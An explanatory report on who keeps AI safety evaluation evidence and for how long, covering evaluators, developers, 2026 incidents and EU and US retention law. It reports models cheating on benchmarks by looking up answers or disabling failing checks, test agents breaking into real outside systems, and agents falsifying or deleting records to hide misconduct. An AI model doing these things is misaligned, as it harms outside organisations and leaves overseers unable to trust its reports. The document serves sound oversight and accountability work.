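# Who keeps the evidence from AI safety evaluations, and for how long?

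## What is evaluation evidence, and who produces it?

An AI safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do harm, or tends to. One evaluation might measure how well a model breaks into computer networks; another might check whether it recognises a heart attack from a patient's description. The developer, the firm that trains the model and first supplies it, runs many of these tests. Outside evaluators run others. They include companies such as the security-testing firm Irregular, non-profits such as METR, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

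Evaluation evidence is everything a person would need to check a test later, including the questions, the code and the model's responses. Most readers of the results see only a score and a few pages about it, while most of the material behind the score stays private. A hospital or a bank may use a product for years after someone tested the model inside it. People may dispute what the product did for years after that, and they can check the old test only if somebody kept the evidence.

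### One evaluation, from task to score

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a general-purpose model, and an outside evaluator tests how safely it handles medical emergencies. The model attempts each of 2,000 tasks five times, because language models answer differently from one attempt to the next. The test produces 10,000 transcripts, each the full record of one run. At about 200 kB each, they total 2 GB, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. The evaluator uses software hosted by another firm, a tool vendor, and the logs are stored on that vendor's platform.

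An integrator (a firm that builds products on other firms' models) turns the model into an emergency triage assistant, which helps staff decide which patients to see first. A hospital (the deployer) starts using it in January 2028. The supply contract ends in 2031, the evaluator closes in 2032, and a patient sues in 2035.

A test runs roughly as follows, and each step produces material that can be kept. The evaluator writes the tasks and the answers it hopes for. A program called the harness gives each task to the model, along with any tools and limits, and records what happens. A grader then marks each run. The grader may be a few lines of code that look for the right answer, a person with a marking guide, or a second language model. The evaluator then combines the marks, perhaps 10,000 of them, into a single number and writes a report.

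| Record | What someone could check with it in 2035 |
|---|---|
| Test items and intended answers | Whether any task resembled the patient's case |
| Harness code | Which tools the model had, and whether a bug distorted the result |
| Settings (instructions, limits, network access) | Whether the test conditions were anything like the hospital's |
| Identity of the model snapshot, the fixed version under test | Whether the hospital's assistant ran on the same model |
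| Transcripts | What the model did, and how it reached a right or wrong answer |
| Grader outputs, with the grader's own version and instructions | Whether the marks were correct |
| Analysis files | Which runs the evaluator dropped, and how it computed the score |
| Report | What the evaluator claimed at the time, and with what caveats |

Evaluators may need settings and transcripts to explain an unexpected score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which the player must find a hidden string. The score was lower than the researchers expected. The transcripts showed agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway, so the low score didn't necessarily mean that the model was bad at hacking. A model that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that can't do it,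 but the difference matters for safety decisions because somebody may find a way to persuade the model that refuses.

They then searched for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" to count the refusals. This caught only a few, because models phrase refusals in many ways. So a custodian who keeps a table of keyword hits but discards the text has probably lost the finding. Discarding the routine parts of a log can lose findings too. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) whose error messages included a file path that revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. Researchers only noticed this later.

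Dubois and colleagues also advise removing incomplete runs and personal information before analysis. This is sensible for analysis, but it is risky for an archive if only the cleaned copy survives. The records can also be large. Dubois and colleagues allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, or about 10 MB of text at four characters a token. That is fifty times the figure in the hospital example, but still little for any organisation that can afford to run the test.

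A score may depend on a language model that marked the answers, so a later reader needs to know which model it was and what instructions it had. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose both. It also asks for confidence intervals. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. That interval reflects chance in which questions were on the test, but doesn't account for grading errors or a model that found the answer key.

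### What CAISI found by rereading

In 2025 CAISI built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and Hamin and Edelman published the results that December. They count a model as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, even if it breaks no stated rule. The search found cheating that the automatic grader had passed. On Cybench, some models looked up published solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix real software bugs, some found the later version of the code in which a person had already fixed the bug, and others switched off the failing check.

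The rates were mostly low. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. For SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.1% for looking up answers and 0.2% for gaming the grader. These are all minimums because, although people confirmed every successful case, CAISI accepts that its tool may have missed some. CAISI had also collected the logs for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts on each benchmark, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking models.

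Low failure rates are an argument for keeping every transcript. If 30 of the 10,000 runs in the hospital example (0.3%) went wrong in some way that mattered, an evaluator that saved a random sample of 100 transcripts would have about a 74% chance of saving none of those 30.

Transcripts lose much of their value when separated from the rest of the evidence. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that its reviewing models kept flagging honest solutions as cheating, and became significantly more reliable once researchers gave them the intended solutions. The reviewing models also struggled to infer from a transcript alone whether the evaluated model had passed. Newer tools have similar needs. *Transect* (2026) describes software that condenses a long transcript into a report, using a configuration file that can include the context of the task. Each finding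 in the report links back to its source, so the links stop working if someone deletes the transcript.

Some of the best discoveries came from people reading other people's logs. The SWE-bench project hosts the logs behind its public leaderboard, so when users discovered that models could see future fixes, others could measure how much this had affected the rankings. CAISI learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a preferred setting. Such a difference can change scores considerably. According to CAISI's *Background*, models' performance fell by about 15% when the evaluator Scale AI blocked them from a site that hosted many benchmark answers.

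### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In the summer of 2026 several organisations disclosed that models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The relevant details here are who noticed and whose records they used.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 actions, which staff used to rebuild the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. They could not tell from the log which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intrusion came from its own agents, running in an internal test. According to the blogger Simon Willison, who reconstructed the chronology from a talk by OpenAI staff, the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had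 already done so because of the attack. Until the two companies spoke, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that Hugging Face had been attacked, so nobody could match the transcripts to the log.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look at its own archive. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 stored runs. In six of them, models had gained access to the systems of three organisations in total. The earliest of the six dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which had built the test environments, had known that the machines were online, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Without the stored transcripts, these three incidents might well have stayed unknown. In a footnote, Anthropic writes that it "generally" stores the records of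 benchmark evaluations, but it gives no retention period.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. If the company had deleted transcripts after six months, it would have lost the record of that incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

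It also reinterpreted the first three. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after closer reading and new experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote. A transcript is good evidence of what a model did and wrote, but weaker evidence of why.

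Developers can also learn of incidents after outside evaluators do. OpenAI (2026) learned of two further incidents involving its models from the evaluators concerned, Irregular on 29 July and AISI on 3 August. AISI had found its case when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its research systems. It then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, by automated scan and by hand, and its *Incident Report* attributes unsanctioned actions to agents in 10 of them. The review has not established when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. A disclosure by Meta also involved Irregular's environments, so, as Robinson (2026) points out in an overview for legal and security professionals, one evaluator was involved in three developers' incidents.

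METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face case, best shows how incomplete a large archive can be. It rests on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI selected and supplied. The first batch held only about 285, and METR substantially revised its account after it got the rest. The transcripts gave rough start and end times, but METR had to estimate when each action happened. Most were missing a small piece. Over 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified, though every case METR found was small and easy to spot. OpenAI's report, as summarized in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), also lists models that tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records. When OpenAI replaced a compromised server on 6 July, it wiped the messages that agents had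 left there.

METR also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it after the incident. Anthropic's change of mind in September had depended on being able to run the models. Its researchers restarted them from points partway through the old transcripts, altered what the models saw, and watched whether they behaved differently. Transcripts are more useful while someone can still run the snapshot that produced them, so they can become less useful when developers retire old models.

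### Holding a record, owning it, controlling it, seeing it

A party can "have" evaluation evidence through custody, ownership, control, or a right of access. Custody means holding a record physically or technically, with the power to preserve or delete it. Ownership is a legal claim to the record, which a contract may or may not settle. Control is the power to tell the custodian what to do with the record, or to make the custodian hand it over. A right of access entitles someone to read the record, often for a limited time and on the custodian's premises.

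METR could examine evidence at OpenAI but did not have custody of it. Its staff worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, could request more data but not retrieve it themselves, and agreed that OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader and initially runs for eight weeks. Casar (2026), a US congressman, wrote to OpenAI in September because it had not released the logs he requested in August. A letter from one member of Congress is not a subpoena, so for the time being OpenAI, which holds the logs, decides whether to release them.

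Custodians have decent reasons to be careful. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) include evaluations and logs in the technical information that auditors may need, and note that access to it improves the audit but also raises the security risk. METR is also a custodian, and its rules for staff treat transcripts from a public model as less sensitive than those from an unreleased model or those that include a model's hidden reasoning (METR, 2026).

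American courts ask whether a party has evidence in its "possession, custody or control", and Robinson expects that test to matter for the logs of AI agents. What the law requires anyone to keep is a separate question. In the hospital example, the vendor has custody of the 2 GB of transcripts, and the evaluator controls them through its account, at least until the account closes. The developer has the model snapshot and may also own the transcripts, depending on a contract the hospital has never seen. The integrator knows what instructions it added when it built the triage assistant, and whether it moved to a newer model along the way. The hospital has its own logs of how staff used the assistant, and perhaps a copy of the report. To find out in 2035 whether the published score had any bearing on this patient, a lawyer would need information from nearly all of them.

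## Who holds the evidence now?

### Tests that developers run themselves

A developer that tests its own model starts with all the evidence, from the test items to the snapshot. Nobody else has a copy unless the developer shares one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. This evidence included internal sets of AI research tasks, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey on how staff used the models. Anthropic's report only summarises the results. METR had already seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, so an evaluator can use what it learns in one engagement in the next.

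In May, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Someone who had seen only the headline result would have struggled to raise those objections.

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, check a draft risk report against the company's internal records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. Its review rated the draft largely faithful, but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also criticized Anthropic for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment. A Claude model is not a neutral judge of Anthropic, as the review noted, but it could check the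 draft against internal records that outside readers can't see.

For some tests, two organizations hold evidence from the start. Irregular, which built the environments behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents, is conducting its own investigation, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Anthropic plans broader monitoring of both transcripts and network activity. An investigator would want both, because a transcript shows the command a model sent and a network log shows where the traffic went.

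### Tests that outsiders run through the developer's service

Most outside evaluators can't run a leading commercial model on their own computers. Their harness sends each prompt to the developer's servers, which run the model and return its output. Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't store the prompts or outputs, so the only full transcript is the one the evaluator's harness writes.

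Evaluators have good reason to want developers not to keep their prompts. The test questions could end up in training data, and later models would then score well because they had already seen them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also bars signatories from storing evaluators' test runs without permission.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, compared the developers' practices in the late-2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The models it covers, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and most of the entries are based on the companies' own statements.

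| Developer | Does it store outside evaluators' inputs and outputs? | Who controls what evaluators publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Evaluators publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Not if the evaluator requests zero data retention and it is technically feasible | The company must approve reports on pre-release tests; evaluators can publish freely on tests of the released model |
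| Google DeepMind | No, but some evaluators agree to share prompts and responses | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI | No | Evaluators publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | No | Evaluators publish without company approval once the model is out |

For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the index found no mention of outside testing of the models it covered.

A developer can get the records from the evaluators even if it stores nothing on its own servers. Google DeepMind's staff received raw data and analyses from the evaluators, rated the severity of the outputs and wrote up the results, so there should be at least two copies of the data. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, which Anthropic tried to reproduce. If a developer receives only a summary and the evaluator loses its transcripts, the developer has no copy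 of them.

When an outsider tests a model under zero data retention, the developer also can't look back later for problems that nobody noticed at the time. A scan like Anthropic's in 2026 would miss anything that happened in such a test, unless the evaluator searched its own files.

The evaluator may not be able to replace lost transcripts either. According to the index, the longest continuous access any outsider had before release was two to three weeks at OpenAI and three to five weeks at Google DeepMind. Once access ends, the evaluator needs the developer's help to run the same snapshot again.

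The model's reasoning is even more likely to be lost. Developers often hide it from users, and evaluators may need special access to see it. If the evaluator never receives the reasoning and the developer doesn't store it, nobody has that part of the transcript.

Suppose the evaluator in the hospital example used zero data retention. The evaluator's account with the tool vendor would hold the only copy of the 10,000 transcripts. The developer would have the model but no record of what it did in the test.

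### What evaluators say about their own files

By its own account, METR sorted information into six confidentiality levels as of February 2026, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its output. They call an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR also makes a separate, secret copy of its agent and analysis code for each evaluation, which only the people on that evaluation can open.

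These rules are sensible protection against leaks, but they could make an old evaluation hard to reconstruct. Someone opening the archive in 2035 would need the transcripts, the right copy of the code, and a list showing which snapshot "playful-panda" was. METR may well keep such a list, although its description doesn't mention one. Without it, identifying the snapshot could depend on what a few researchers remember.

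In August, after two security incidents earlier in the year, METR (2026) published a simpler scheme with four categories of data:

- **Published:** transcripts and results that anyone can see.
- **Generic model access:** unpublished results and transcripts that involve only public models.
- **Sensitive model access:** results and outputs from private models, or outputs that include hidden reasoning.
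- **Highly sensitive information:** developers' trade secrets and business information, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

METR keeps the last two categories behind information barriers. The scheme ranks data by how much harm a leak would do, not by how much harm losing the data would do. For example, METR puts public models with zero data retention switched on in the second category. Transcripts from such a model are not especially secret, but METR may have the only copy. An evaluator that planned its backups by confidentiality level could easily give those files too little protection.

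Neither of METR's two descriptions gives a retention or deletion period.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard covers access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's autonomy, transparent methods and sensitive information. SecureBio asks for model snapshots close to the version the developer will release, and for versions without safety filters. It reports which configurations it tested, which tools and settings it used, and how long it had access. Developers can read its reports in advance and mark confidential business information for redaction, but they can't use redaction to hide a bad result. SecureBio says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

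SecureBio also goes further than the standard, in ways that leave it holding more of the evidence. It withholds some tasks from everyone outside the organisation and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the shared tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. When SecureBio runs private tests for developers, it doesn't give them the answers, and it reports only overall statistics so that they can't train towards particular tasks. A developer that wanted to check a disputed mark would have to go back to SecureBio.

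SecureBio's account of its practices doesn't cover how long it keeps transcripts or when it deletes them. SecureBio does promise to publish corrections if it finds errors in its reports. It would need the old transcripts to correct many kinds of error, so the promise gives it a reason to keep them.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, want outside assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", sign confidentiality agreements and follow strict data-handling protocols. An assessor who checks a developer's existing tests may need only documents and results, with some access to the model if the job includes repeating the tests. One who uses independent methods usually needs more time with the model. Outside experts may also design tests for a developer's internal use, and the records of those tests probably end up with the developer.

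The Forum concedes that replication is difficult and may require a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the original marking rules. An assessor who received only the minimum needed for one job may not have enough to let someone repeat the test later. The Forum gives no retention period, so "strict" data handling could mean deleting everything on the last day of a project or storing it securely for ten years. It presents its account as a description of current practice because no agreed standards exist yet.

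### A conclusion without its evidence

Evaluators have also begun to work inside developers, which gives them access to much more evidence, though they may keep much less. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the six METR staff also received company hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. But if METR's notes stay on Anthropic's machines, Anthropic holds its own assessor's working papers.

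METR's work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what readers get from such an arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

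METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is public. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

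Much of the rest is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could share those conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than silent omission, but they can't weigh it themselves. This matters because METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

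Anthropic shared a private version of its August report with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The public version put the speed-up in Anthropic's research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have had little chance of noticing that the judgement was so close.

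Redactions don't always matter this much. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for its model Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions and judged that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise found that, with a few marked exceptions, the redacted information was unimportant to its conclusions.

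The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that private access can be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that auditing works when companies make standard claims and there are settled ways to test them, and that neither condition holds yet for the risk of losing control of AI. If experts still disagree about what the evidence means, one team's verdict is a weak substitute for letting other experts see it. Her argument is also a reason to preserve evidence that is too sensitive to publish now. Trade secrets about training methods probably lose their commercial value within a few years, and outsiders could then check METR's judgement if someone still had the files.

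OpenAI has started to do the same. On 16 November it signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### What integrators and deployers receive

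Contracts between developers and their customers are mostly private, so outsiders can't easily tell what a large customer can negotiate. Everyone can get the technical documentation and the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's testing. Customers often get even outside evaluators' findings in the developer's words. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own summaries of what evaluators had found. OpenAI let the evaluators check its summary for accuracy but had the final say on what went into the system card. SecureBio now publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where it can, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

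Customers probably rarely receive raw logs. This is an inference from the rules that evaluators and developers publish. METR limits access to private models' output even among its own staff, and SecureBio withholds answers even from the developer. METR does publish some transcripts, and the SWE-bench project hosts others. But a hospital that asked an evaluator for the transcripts of a pre-release test would be requesting some of the evaluator's most closely guarded files. The hospital might not even know whom to ask. Google DeepMind, for example, did not individually name the outside evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

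A system card may also describe tests of a model slightly different from the one released. AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of GPT-5 as well as the final release candidates. xAI told the Institute that it had released the same version that went through the last round of safety tests. An integrator needs to know which snapshot each result belongs to, and a general summary may not include this. In the hospital example, the triage firm would have the system card and its own test results, and the hospital would have whatever the firm passed on.

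### The auditors due by 31 December

More outsiders will soon be handling this evidence. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that included independent audits. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the arrangement is a form of self-regulation. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will each hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

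The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. None of the five commitments mentions the auditors' records. The developer would meet its deadline whether an auditor copied the evidence and kept it for a decade or read it on the developer's screens and left with only a signed opinion.

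## What does the law require to be kept, and for how long?

Most of the record-keeping described so far is voluntary. Companies that sell or use AI in the EU also have legal duties under the EU AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws about the most advanced models. All of these laws require companies to keep some documents about safety tests, but few of their provisions cover the transcripts of those tests, and none sets a retention period for an outside evaluator's files.

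### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the hospital example, the developer is the provider of the general-purpose model, and the integrator is the provider of the triage assistant.

The Act's longest list of duties concerns "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, sorting job applications and triaging emergency patients. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws regulate for safety, such as medical devices and lifts.

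Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep certain documents available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. These are the technical documentation, the documentation of the quality management system, the declaration that the system complies with EU law, and any approvals or decisions from an outside body that assessed it. Each member state must also set rules for keeping these documents available if the provider goes bankrupt before the ten years are up.

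Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, including "test logs and all test reports". The Act doesn't define a test log, so it's unclear whether this covers raw test records. The natural reading includes transcripts, because a log of a language model's test is of little use without the model's answers. A provider could still argue that a list of tasks with pass or fail marks is enough. If the natural reading is right, this is the only provision in any of these laws that makes a company keep a full set of transcripts.

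Even then, the duty covers only tests of the finished system, which the integrator runs or commissions. An integrator can't file the logs of an earlier test of the underlying model if it never received them. Many integrators are also small companies, which are allowed to write simplified technical documentation.

The Act has separate rules for the logs of a system in use. High-risk systems must record certain events automatically while they run. Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26(6) the deployer, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. The logs may show what the triage assistant did on a given night in the hospital, but not how it performed in a test two years earlier. They may not include the full text of its advice, because the Act requires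 the recording of only those events that help people spot risks and monitor the system.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The EU said that technical standards and national supervision had arrived late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A system that reaches the market before the relevant start date is generally exempt unless the provider later changes its design significantly, so the delay also reduces the number of systems whose test logs anyone has to keep.

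### What a supplier must pass on

The integrator depends on the developer for information about the model. Article 25 requires a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The integrator and developer could agree that the developer will hand over its test records, or keep them for ten years, but the article does not require them to.

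Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep two sets of documents up to date. One set, which regulators can request, includes the results of the model's evaluation. For the most advanced models, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of how the developer evaluated the model, including the criteria and metrics, and of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

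The other set is for integrators. Annex XII lists its minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, the formats it accepts, its licence, its acceptable uses and some information about the data used to train and test it. Evaluation results are not on the list. An integrator that wants them could point to Article 53's broader requirement that the information give integrators a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. That is a decent argument for getting scores and known weaknesses, but a poor one for getting 10,000 transcripts. The hospital is one step further down the supply chain, and Article 53 doesn't directly entitle it to any of this information.

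These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the 2026 postponement did not change them. Article 53 sets no retention period. However, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and Article 54 requires the representative to keep a copy of the documentation prepared for regulators for ten years after the model's release. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so their documentation should have at least two custodians. Open-source models are exempt unless they are among the most advanced.

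If the hospital put its own name on the triage assistant or substantially modified it, the hospital would become the provider and take over the ten-year duty. The integrator would then have to give the hospital the information it needed to comply.

### The EU code for the most advanced models

The EU's voluntary code of practice adds some detail. A developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The record-keeping rules for safety tests are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to models with "systemic risk". The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

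By the time it releases such a model, a signatory must normally give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The report contains all the evaluation results that matter for systemic risk and describes the tasks, how the developer scored them and how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities. Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any transcripts that materially inform the developer's view of a risk. If the AI Office later asks for more random samples, the developer must supply a "sufficiently large number".

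The AI Office sees the full report, except for redactions that national security law requires. This gives a public body its own copy of a few transcripts, which no other rule discussed here does. But five random samples can easily miss rare failures. If 30 of an evaluation's 10,000 runs went wrong, five samples would have about a 1.5% chance of including any of the 30. The AI Office would need about 950 samples for a 95% chance.

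The AI Office could ask for 950 transcripts, but the developer can supply them only if it still has them. Measure 7.3 sets no retention period and no deadline for the request. A cautious developer would keep every transcript for as long as the AI Office might plausibly want more, but a less cautious one could delete the unsubmitted ones soon after filing.

Measure 10.1 requires the developer to keep "a detailed description of the model evaluations", including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model's release. The developer must also track the main decisions in its risk assessment and its reasons for them, but the code sets no period for those.

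A detailed description can still leave out what a later investigator needs. Suppose this rule had covered the 10,000 runs of the emergency test. The description might state that the model was given 2,000 cases five times each and could consult a medical reference work, that a second language model marked the answers, and that 94% were right. A reader in 2035 could judge from this whether the test was sensible, but not whether the 600 wrong answers were mostly harmless excess caution or included advice to send heart attack patients home. The reader also couldn't check the 9,400 answers that the second model marked as right. A description can't include problems that nobody has found yet, such as the cheating that CAISI later discovered in its old logs.

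The code requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. A developer can demonstrate this by, for example, giving the AI Office enough of the test data and code, or having independent researchers repeat the test. But the requirement sets no limit on how long a test must stay repeatable. Repeating one in 2035 would require the original model snapshot, and the code has no rule about how long developers must keep old snapshots.

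Measure 9.4 sets a separate rule for incident records. A signatory keeps the relevant information it has gathered about a serious incident for at least five years from the incident or the documentation, whichever is later. The required information includes the chain of events, the inputs and a description of the outputs that contributed, so the rule should cover the transcripts that investigators collect.

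The chapter's preamble warns that information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident, and it calls for companies to track relevant information in advance. But the five-year rule protects only what a company has already gathered. Measure 9.4 would probably not have stopped Anthropic from deleting the transcripts of its January 2026 incident before it noticed the incident that August.

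For outside evaluations, by contrast, Appendix 3.5 of the code forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. This protects the test questions and stops the developer from watching a test that is meant to be independent. But the evaluator isn't a signatory, and the code doesn't require evaluators to keep anything. Without the evaluator's permission, then, the code requires nobody to keep the transcripts.

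The developer and the evaluator could solve this by agreement. The ban covers both storing and analysing the records, but the evaluator could let the developer store them as a sealed backup without analysing them. If the outside tests count as relevant evaluations, the developer will need something from the evaluator anyway, because it must give the AI Office five samples from each evaluation and can't take them from records it hasn't stored.

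### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws apply to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of their duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. Its full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, among other reasons, but it must then describe and justify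 the redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years.

This is the law's only retention period for safety information, and it applies only to information that a developer redacts from a published document. If a developer publishes a sentence with a score blacked out, it must keep the score. It doesn't have to keep the transcripts behind the score, because they were never part of the published document. A developer that publishes a short summary with nothing blacked out doesn't have to keep anything under this rule.

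The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed on 19 December 2025, was much stronger. It required large developers to record information on the specific tests and results behind their safety assessments. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the information had to contain "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to keep it for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

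A developer that complied would therefore have kept most of the evaluation evidence, from the tasks to the marking rules. It might not have kept transcripts, because the act covered "test results", which could mean scores alone, and a person can repeat a procedure without seeing transcripts from the first run. The developer also had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible". Still, no other law discussed here has required test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the test.

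The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that contains no duty to record or keep information about tests. Under the new article, as in California, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The first version was due to take effect 90 days after its signing, or about 19 March, so the duty to keep replicable test records may technically have been in effect for about a week.

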